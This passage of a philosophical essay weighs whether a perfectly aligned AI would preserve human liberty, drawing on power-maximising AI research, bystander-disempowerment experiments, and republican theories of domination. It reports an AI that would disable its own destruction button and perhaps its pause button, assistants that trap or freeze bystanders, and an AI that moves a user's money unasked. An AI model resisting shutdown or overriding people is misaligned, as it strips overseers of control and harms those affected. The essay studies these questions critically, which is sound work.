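Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could achieve if she tried. Their AI holds no beliefs about which of these goals she actually has. If V(g) is her chance of achieving goal g, her power in bits is

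W = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain has a power of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes of its own, has four goals with a 50% chance each. Her power is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more.

In all five training runs in a small simulated world, Heitzig and Potham's robot fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way so that a person could pass. It did this without ever guessing where the person wanted to go. An AI of this kind doesn't have the off-switch robot's reason to stop asking, because it never draws a conclusion about what the person wants.

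It also responds differently to her mistakes. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) consider a person who gives the wrong command 10% of the time. In their model, the AI asks her to confirm a command once before acting on it. After accounting for the delay, this raises her chance of getting what she meant from about 89% to 96%. In the off-switch game, the same error rate led Ruth's assistant to move her savings without asking her.

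### Options that people want to give up

An AI that maximises people's options can stop them from living as they choose. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of holiday after having a child. Few people would want an AI to discourage them from having children to protect their choice of holidays. Marriage, religious vows and long training also rule out other ways of living, and many people value them partly for that reason.

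Ruth's bet raises the same problem. She will have fewer options if she loses her savings. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to weigh the power a person gains from having the means to harm herself against the power she may lose by using them, and to provide the means only if she seems unlikely to use them. Such an AI might keep the betting site open to someone who would never use it and close it to Ruth. It would restrict her present liberty to protect her future liberty, as an AI that gave freedom strict priority might do.

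The AI might also protect itself. Heitzig and Potham conclude that their AI would generally let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. They say these effects aren't clearly undesirable, since the AI would disable a button only when doing so increased people's total power. But a person who wants to live without the AI would have good reason to call this a loss of liberty, even if its help gave her more options.

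Heitzig and Potham also had to decide how to compare one person's options with another's. In the 2025 version, each person contributes −2^(−W) to the total. Two people with one bit each contribute −½ − ½ = −1. If the AI takes away one person's last bit, that person contributes −1, and the total stays below −1 however much the other gains. That last bit looks like a right that the AI may not trade away.

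But it protects someone only against a gain by one other person. If three people have one bit each, the total is −1.5. The AI would take away one person's last choice to raise the other two people to three bits each, because the total would rise to −1 − ⅛ − ⅛ = −1.25. The later paper sets each person's contribution to −2^(−ξW) and proves that the last bit is safe from gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting each person in a town of 10,000 from gains by all the others would require ξ to be at least 13.3. Designers therefore have to choose how strong the right is, even in a system built to preserve people's power.

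### When helping one person limits another

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. Some assistants tried to increase the user's influence over the future, while others inferred the user's goal and pursued it. They counted a bystander as disempowered if he had less influence than he would have with an assistant that acted at random. They tested 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

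| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when the assistant increases the user's influence | Bystander disempowered when the assistant pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants was designed to harm anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself. Another left him trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistants that could freeze him did so most when pursuing the user's goal, probably because his movements got in the way.

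Pursuing one person's known goal is close to what the argument from definition requires of an AI with a single user. In this experiment, it was no better for bystanders than empowering the user. The two approaches didn't differ significantly in the first two rows, but pursuing the user's goal was much worse for bystanders once the assistant was powerful. These are toy worlds, and the bystanders couldn't learn to respond or complain, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often real assistants would harm bystanders. But the experiment does show that an assistant can faithfully serve its user and leave someone else with less control.

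Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's influence. It increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered him, and made no significant difference in the rest. Users did significantly worse at reaching their own goals. Yang and colleagues see no obviously correct weights, so even an assistant designed to promote liberty needs some way to divide it among people who want incompatible things.

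### Stating autonomy separately

A developer writing down how its model should behave faces a similar choice. It could name respect for people's decisions as a separate principle, or describe good values in general and expect that respect to follow. If the model has to derive the respect for itself, it may conclude that it should ask Ruth because she knows best what she wants. That is a good reason today, but it becomes less persuasive as the model learns more about her.

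A separate principle of respecting the user's choices applies even when the model knows what she wants, but its wording matters. "Consider the user's autonomy" lets the model weigh autonomy against other goals, while "Don't move a user's money without her agreement" is closer to a side constraint, a limit that other goals can't override. If the developer wants the rule to protect the user from a model that understands her perfectly, the rule can't make an exception for cases where the model is sure it is right.

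## Are people free if a powerful AI merely chooses not to interfere?

Suppose Ruth's developer adopts the strictest version of that rule, which is that her assistant never moves her money without her agreement. The assistant will always follow it, because it is perfectly aligned with her values and breaking the rule would violate them. But it still holds the password to her account, and nobody could stop it if it tried to empty the account. Ruth has negative liberty but not republican liberty. If republicans are right to call her unfree, the argument from definition fails however well the AI behaves.

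### Pettit's account of domination

Philip Pettit defines domination by three conditions. One agent dominates another to the extent that

1. it has the power to interfere with what the other does
2. it can use this power arbitrarily
3. the power covers at least some of the choices open to the other.

Pettit's *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* describes three ways of interfering with an option: removing it, replacing it with a worse one, and misrepresenting it. Ruth's assistant could block the betting site, charge her £50 for every bet, or tell her that the site has closed down. In Pettit's sense, the assistant also controls her choice if it does none of these things but could do any of them whenever it liked. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit agrees that every door must be open, including those a person will never use, but adds that there must be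 no doorkeeper who can shut them at will.

He contrasts both views with that of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing what they want. The table applies the three views to Ruth.

| What the assistant does | Hobbes | Berlin | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a bet she wants to make | Unfree | Unfree | Unfree |
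| Blocks a bet she doesn't want to make | Free | Unfree | Unfree |
| Blocks nothing, but could block any bet at will | Free | Free | Unfree |

The bottom row is the case of the kind master. Pettit gives modern parallels, such as a husband whose society grants him powers over his wife, or an employer who may fire people at will. These people may be generous, and may even wish they didn't have the power, but their dependants can choose as they wish only while that goodwill lasts. A perfectly aligned AI might also regret its power over people, but on Pettit's view that wouldn't free them.

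In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forces it to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. Interference can therefore be arbitrary without being random or malicious. He uses this definition to explain why a tax need not make people unfree if democratic institutions force the government to answer to them. He later preferred the term "uncontrolled interference". Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, takes this to mean that the person interfered with has no reliable way to control the power used on her.

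For governments, the two definitions give much the same result, because people force a government to track their interests mainly by controlling it. The definitions could give different results for AI, because engineers might build a machine that has to track people's interests but that those people can't control.

On either definition, good intentions aren't enough. Pettit treats paternalism as a clear example of domination, because the helper acts on his own view of what is good for you. Power is acceptable when people can effectively contest its use. They must be able to speak for themselves in public discussion and challenge any idea that guides the state's actions, and they must have some prospect of getting a decision changed.

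Pettit also offers a rough practical check called the "eyeball test". People are free if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to feel fear or deference because of the other's greater power to interfere. Since the test depends on whether there is good reason for these feelings, a servant bold enough to meet his master's eye is still unfree, and a citizen too shy to meet anyone's eye may be free. The test also allows unequal wealth, so one person may travel by private plane and another by bus, as long as neither has to worry about what the other could do to her.

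### Sparrow's argument

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if computers ever took control, people who were lucky might be kept as pets. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, has since said he would welcome this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that becoming pets would be a disaster even if our owners were kind, because a pet is free to roam the house only while its owner allows it.

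1. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person, would have the power to interfere in people's choices, and people would be unable to stop it.
2. If it were friendly, it would hold back only because it wanted to.
3. An agent that can interfere whenever it wants to dominates people, even if it never does.
4. People whom another agent dominates aren't free.
5. So people wouldn't be free under a superintelligent AI, however friendly it was.

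Sparrow concludes that anyone who cares about freedom and thinks such an AI is a real prospect has strong reason to halt the research that might produce it. He regards work on making AI friendly as a distraction.

Sparrow considers several replies. One is that a friendly AI might interfere only when this was in people's interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who does this is still a dictator. Another is that the AI might ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow grants that this suggestion has some merit, but he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens who aren't persuaded can check it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Writers who worry about superintelligence expect it to defeat any such attempt, which is why they are so anxious for it to be friendly.

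Perhaps the AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. He concedes that people could remain free if the AI *could not* act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

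Sparrow doubts that limiting a machine's desires in this way would work. A machine with such limits might not count as an agent at all, and so might not be genuinely intelligent. People probably couldn't impose the limits on a superintelligence. And if they succeeded, they might be stuck with a machine whose fixed idea of their interests gradually diverged from their own.

He also thinks that people would fail the eyeball test, because they would have reason to flatter the AI in case it turned against them and would find it hard to plan while wondering how it might react. These are serious harms, but a perfectly aligned AI wouldn't reward flattery, and people who knew it was perfectly aligned would have nothing to worry about. They might even pass the test as Pettit words it, because they would have no good reason for fear, but they would still fail his three conditions. The republican case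 against a perfect AI therefore rests on the AI's power alone, not on the fear and flattery that make the lives of real subordinates miserable.

### Luck's reply

The philosopher Morgan Luck accepts that Sparrow's argument matters a great deal. A friendly superintelligence is supposed to be the best outcome of building superintelligence, so if even that is bad, there is little reason to try. Similarly, people board planes despite a small risk of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that ended with everyone released after a few traumatic days, they would stay at home whatever the odds.

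Luck tests the argument by applying it to an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God who may never intervene in the world. Such a God could still interfere in anyone's choices, and people couldn't control whether that happened. Nor could they overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If Sparrow is right, people who want to be free should want this God not to exist. Luck expects many to find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could.

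Some republicans will accept it. Others may suspect that the comparison makes AI look better than it should. Luck cites research in which people thought more positively about AI when asked to consider it in relation to God, and openly hopes to draw on that association. But people who trust God usually do so within a religion that gives them reasons, and those reasons don't apply to a machine.

The comparison with God is a stronger objection to Sparrow's doubt that an AI that couldn't want to harm people would be an agent. Theologians regard God as an agent even though a perfectly good God can't want to do wrong. Most people also can't want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent. So such an AI might be an agent too.

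Luck then asks whether people should want an AI that can't act against their interests. He describes two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to transform themselves, become decadent despite its efforts, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates humanity.

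Luck concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free rather than maximally free. The right kind of dominator would leave them as much freedom as possible while remaining able to interfere when that was right, taking into account the downsides of interfering. He thinks it would be wrong to step in when a parent scolds a child slightly too harshly, but right when a parent burns a child with a cigarette.

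Luck's other comparison is with parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children to some extent, because removing that power completely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She wants families to be arranged to involve as little domination as possible. Luck uses the example to show that domination is sometimes permissible, without claiming that adults are like children.

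Luck's reply to Sparrow doesn't help the argument from definition. Luck accepts that people would be less free under a friendly superintelligence, and denies only that this must be bad. A defender who follows him can no longer claim that a perfectly aligned AI would preserve freedom, and has to argue instead that what people got in exchange was worth the loss. Luck also isn't confident that an AI would be the right kind of dominator.

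His two futures also prove less than he needs. The AI in the better one prevents an attack on others, and most defenders of liberty already allow force for that purpose. A republican can add that humanity was about to dominate the aliens, so restraining it protected somebody's freedom. The example doesn't show that the restraint has to come from an agent nobody controls. People might have given the AI the power in advance to stop wars of conquest, with a long notice period for changing it, much as Andrea gave Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard. The AI could then have stopped the attack under an arrangement people had made for themselves. The arrangement would fail if people had given notice of a change early enough, so Luck could still say that only an uncontrolled AI would have been certain to save the aliens.

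### Does only the chance of interference matter?

Sparrow and Luck assume that unused power makes people unfree. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of negative liberty, think they don't need that assumption to explain what is wrong with having a master. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they and other liberal theorists measure negative freedom by the *combinations* of actions open to a person, and by how likely others would be to prevent each combination if she attempted it.

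Suppose Ruth's assistant is vain, and locks her account if she places a bet on a day when she has criticised it. She can either bet or save, and either praise the assistant or criticise it, which makes four combinations. Let pᵢ be the probability that someone would stop her if she tried combination i. A simple measure of her freedom is then

F = Σ(1 − pᵢ).

The vain assistant would certainly prevent her from criticising it and then betting, so F is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. She can still bet or criticise it, but not both. If there is only a 20% chance that her assistant is vain, F is 3.8. If it is perfectly aligned and would never stop her from doing any of these things, F is 4, the same as if it had no power over her account.

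This explains why the slave of a kind master is usually less free than other people. Masters change their minds, lose their tempers and die, so a slave is more likely to face interference than someone without a master. Even while the master is in a good mood, the slave may have to act submissively to keep him in it. Carter and Kramer can therefore condemn ordinary masters almost as strongly as Pettit does. But they have nothing to condemn in a perfectly aligned AI that leaves people alone, because its chance of interfering is zero by assumption.

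Pettit's answer builds on an objection Berlin made to views like Hobbes's. If being free only means that nobody stops you from doing what you want, a prisoner can free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. Pettit thinks it is just as absurd that a prisoner could free himself by ingratiating himself with the guard. If you were free whenever a powerful person was unlikely to interfere, someone who successfully flattered his master would be as free as someone who had no master.

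Carter and Kramer have a fairly good reply. Learning to love a cell doesn't change F, because F depends on what would happen if the prisoner tried to leave, and the door would still be locked. Charming the guard may change what would happen. If the guard will now let him go, the prisoner can walk out, so it isn't absurd to say that he has gained some freedom. If he has to keep charming the guard, that lowers his freedom under the formula, as it does with the vain assistant.

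Pettit can respond that the prisoner who charms the guard gains options but is still under the guard's control. People who align an AI with their values are likewise still under its control. In effect, they have trained a guard to be fond of everyone. If charming a guard doesn't make a prisoner free, it isn't obvious why training an AI would make people free.

Most people share the intuition that a kind master's slave is unfree. Goldwater argues that the cases republicans describe as unfreedom without interference actually involve interference. For instance, a slave with an indulgent master may live under laws that would have him caught if he left. If Goldwater is right, the intuition is little evidence about whether people are free under an agent that never interferes.

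If a powerful AI would stop people from getting rid of it, that option is already closed to them, and a theorist of negative liberty can count this as a loss of freedom even if nobody has tried. To leave people with full negative freedom, the AI would therefore have to let them replace it, as well as refrain from interfering in their everyday lives. Republican theorists would welcome such an AI, but they would want people to be able to replace it whether or not it allowed them to.

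It also matters whose probability counts. The chance that a perfectly aligned AI will interfere is zero, but Ruth can't look inside the AI to confirm that it is perfectly aligned. On her evidence, the chance may be 5%, and she may reasonably keep some cash under her mattress. If liberty depends on the real chance, Ruth is free but doesn't know it. That may be an acceptable view of liberty, but it would do little to reassure her.

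### Are people free from anyone's power?

Republicans who reject probability as the test of freedom have mostly replied that interference must be impossible, not just unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this asks too much, since somebody could always stab you as you walk down the street. Carter, who wrote the entry with Huseynli (see *Notes to Positive and Negative Liberty*), is a party to the dispute, so its account of the republican position isn't neutral. But the difficulty is real, and republicans have tried to resolve it.

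Republican theorists first held that people are free only if nobody can interfere *with impunity*. A stranger who stabs you, for example, will probably go to prison. But it is unclear how often attackers must be caught to meet this requirement, and even if the police caught every one, there would still be victims. The test is easier to apply to a superintelligent AI. If nobody can arrest it, fine it or switch it off, it can act with complete impunity, so by this test it dominates everyone.

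Thomas Simpson's objection is harder to answer. However strong you are, some group of other people could overpower you if they cooperated. If the mere ability to interfere is domination, then such groups already dominate everyone, and republican freedom can't exist. On that view, an AI with power over everyone wouldn't take that freedom away, because no one had it before.

Frank Lovett and Pettit answer that a group dominates you only if it is a "capable team", whose members know one another's intentions and have an obvious way of acting together. Two strangers who would each like to mug you aren't such a team. Simpson replies that large or well-placed groups will still qualify. Even if he is right, a single AI that runs the banks differs from most crowds because it doesn't need to recruit anyone. The members of a crowd have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry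 it out, and many plots fail at one of these stages. Separate AI systems might also be a capable team if they could communicate well and had the same aims.

Lovett has also proposed, with Sean Ingham, that possible interference is "ignorable" if learning that the person with power is benevolent would make no practical difference. In a traditional society where husbands usually control their wives, news that one husband is benevolent might lead an employer to offer his wife a job. The possibility that he was a tyrant had been affecting her life, so she is dominated. Where people already expect husbands to leave their wives alone, the same news changes nothing, and his wife is free.

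By this test, perfect alignment would free people only once it was common knowledge. Suppose everyone learned tomorrow that the AI running their banks was perfectly aligned. If they then stopped hoarding cash and started criticising the AI openly, the possibility that it was a tyrant had been shaping their lives, so it had dominated them even though it was perfectly aligned all along. If everyone had already known, the news would change nothing, and they would be free.

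Critics have two objections to ignorability. They suspect that it is just low probability, since people can ignore a danger when it is unlikely enough. They also give the example of a terminally ill, depressed wife who has no wish to leave the house, although her husband could lock her in. Nobody would behave differently on learning that he would never do so, so the test implies that she is free, even though he still has the power. A population that had lost all interest in running its own affairs would pass the test for the same reason, which suggests that ignorability can't protect people who are content to be dependent.

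### Can design count as control?

Sparrow's concession gives defenders a possible reply. They may use "perfect alignment" to mean that the AI's makers have built it so that it can't behave badly, not just that it will behave well. Comparing three kinds of AI can show whether that would help. The first happens to share people's values. The second is hard-wired to serve their interests. The third is answerable to the people it affects, who can contest its decisions, correct it and replace it whether or not it agrees.

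| AI | If only the chance of interference matters | If power must be forced to track people's interests | If the people affected must control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens to share people's values | Free | Not free | Not free |
| Hard-wired to serve their interests | Free | Free, if it tracks their interests as they judge them | Not free, unless they control the design |
| Answerable to the people it affects | As free as its errors are rare | Free, if their challenges succeed when they should | Free, if everyone shares in the control |

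An AI that happens to share people's values is a kind master. Its training might have turned out differently, and only its own motives stop it from interfering.

The hard-wired AI is more difficult to classify. A safe that opens only with Ruth's key has no power over her money and doesn't choose to keep thieves out. If an AI can't want to move her money without her agreement, it may be more like the safe than like a master. Pettit gives this view some support when he says that domination comes in degrees, and that an agent's ability to interfere depends partly on how psychologically congenial it finds intrusion. An AI that found intrusion unthinkable would therefore dominate people less, and perhaps hardly at all. But by this standard, a husband who would hate to control his wife would also dominate her less, and republicans want to say that she needs the law's protection whatever his character.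 They could reply that his character might change and the AI's can't. That reply depends on how secure people are against interference, which brings republicans closer to Carter and Kramer.

What the engineers hard-wire also matters. Suppose a company builds in its best account of human interests, and the next generation judges its interests differently. The AI must still follow the company's account, so the new generation lives under a decision that dead engineers made. If the company had instead made the AI unable to resist people's current judgements, expressed through a fair vote, the design would have given people control. But that AI would also have to help with the conquest in Luck's first future, because a machine that always yields to people's considered decisions can't also stop the worst of them.

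A hard-wired AI may not be an agent, as Sparrow suspected, but that doesn't settle whether people are free under it. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no wills and so can't dominate anyone. They think rule by algorithm could even reduce domination, because it leaves less to the discretion of officials, whose judgement varies with hunger, pride and mood. But they accept that an algorithm can pass on the will of its creators. If a bank uses one to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. So even if the AI has no will of its own, Ruth may be just as dominated by whoever can change its settings.

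An answerable AI comes closest to what republicans want, and they may prefer it even if it makes mistakes. Suppose that once a year one assistant wrongly delays a payment of Ruth's until she overrules it, while another never makes a mistake but can't be overruled. Ruth is slightly freer with the flawless assistant on the probability view, but on Pettit's view she is freer with the one that makes mistakes, as long as overruling it works.

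Making a very powerful AI answerable may be impossible. It might talk people out of every complaint, or they might depend on it so heavily that replacing it would shut down hospitals. The power to replace it also has to be shared. If only the company's directors can do it, they dominate everyone else through the AI, just as a ruler would if the AI were aligned with him alone. Designers could reduce these problems by keeping any one system less capable, spreading its tasks among several providers, and making sure people can still run essential services without it. These measures limit what the AI can do, so a developer who completely trusted its motives would see little reason for them.

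Defenders can also use the republican argument themselves. If people value not being dominated, a perfectly aligned AI will know this and give up its uncontrolled power. It might teach people to run the banks, hand over its passwords and help them build an off switch that it can't disable. This is the best version of the argument from definition to use against a republican, because it doesn't require anyone to accept a kind master.

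Whether a perfectly aligned AI would make people free by giving up its power depends partly on whether it can bind itself. A king who grants his subjects a constitution frees them only if he can't revoke it at will. If a superintelligence could always defeat the off switch it had helped to build, people would still depend on its goodwill. It also depends on how much people want control compared with what they would lose. If they would rather keep cheap medicine that only an uncontrolled AI can provide, an AI that weighs their preferences will keep its power. The AI would also have to be perfectly aligned before it gave up its power, when people couldn't correct it if it wasn't.

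### Domination by present systems

Hamilton thinks recommendation and advertising algorithms already dominate people, even though they are far from superintelligent. In his example, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he worries that advertisements for rings might appear on his other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to avoid what an algorithm might do, as a slave changes his to keep his master happy.

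The comparison is strained. Hamilton says that interference must be more or less intentional to be unjust, and that taking a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro by accident doesn't count. An advertisement that happens to reveal a proposal seems similarly accidental. The man can also easily avoid the problem by using a private window, and a slave has no such easy way out.

Hamilton's argument is stronger when applied to companies' power over what people read. Research that Facebook helped carry out found that what users saw in their news feeds affected how positive or negative their own posts were. Some recent studies have found less harm from news feed algorithms than critics feared. Hamilton replies that this doesn't affect his argument, because a company that could manipulate its users without answering to them dominates them even if it doesn't manipulate them. He accepts that newspapers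 and television stations may have similar power.

Users can delete their accounts, but he doesn't think this frees them. Avoiding data collection altogether would mean giving up most of the internet, including services that people need for work. Someone who left would still live under politicians elected by other users. It is also hard for any one country to hold the companies to account. The company X complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some posts before an important election, and Turkish voters had no say in its decision. Many people would agree with OpenAI's decision to cut off a man's access after he used ChatGPT to create a chatbot candidate for mayor, but a private company made that decision.

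Hamilton argues that users lack what Pettit calls "antipower", the ability to exercise power in return over those who have power over them. Pettit suggests three ways to provide it: protect the weak, regulate how the strong use their resources, and give the weak new resources. Hamilton wants platforms to explain their recommendations and let users override them. He also wants institutions that can hold companies to account across borders, and points to the European Union's Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act as steps toward this.

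Many platforms already let users mark a post as "Not Interested", and Apple lets them ask an app not to track them. Hamilton counts these controls as antipower, but a platform that added such a button voluntarily can remove it whenever it likes. A law requiring the button would change this, if the users' government could enforce it against a company based abroad.
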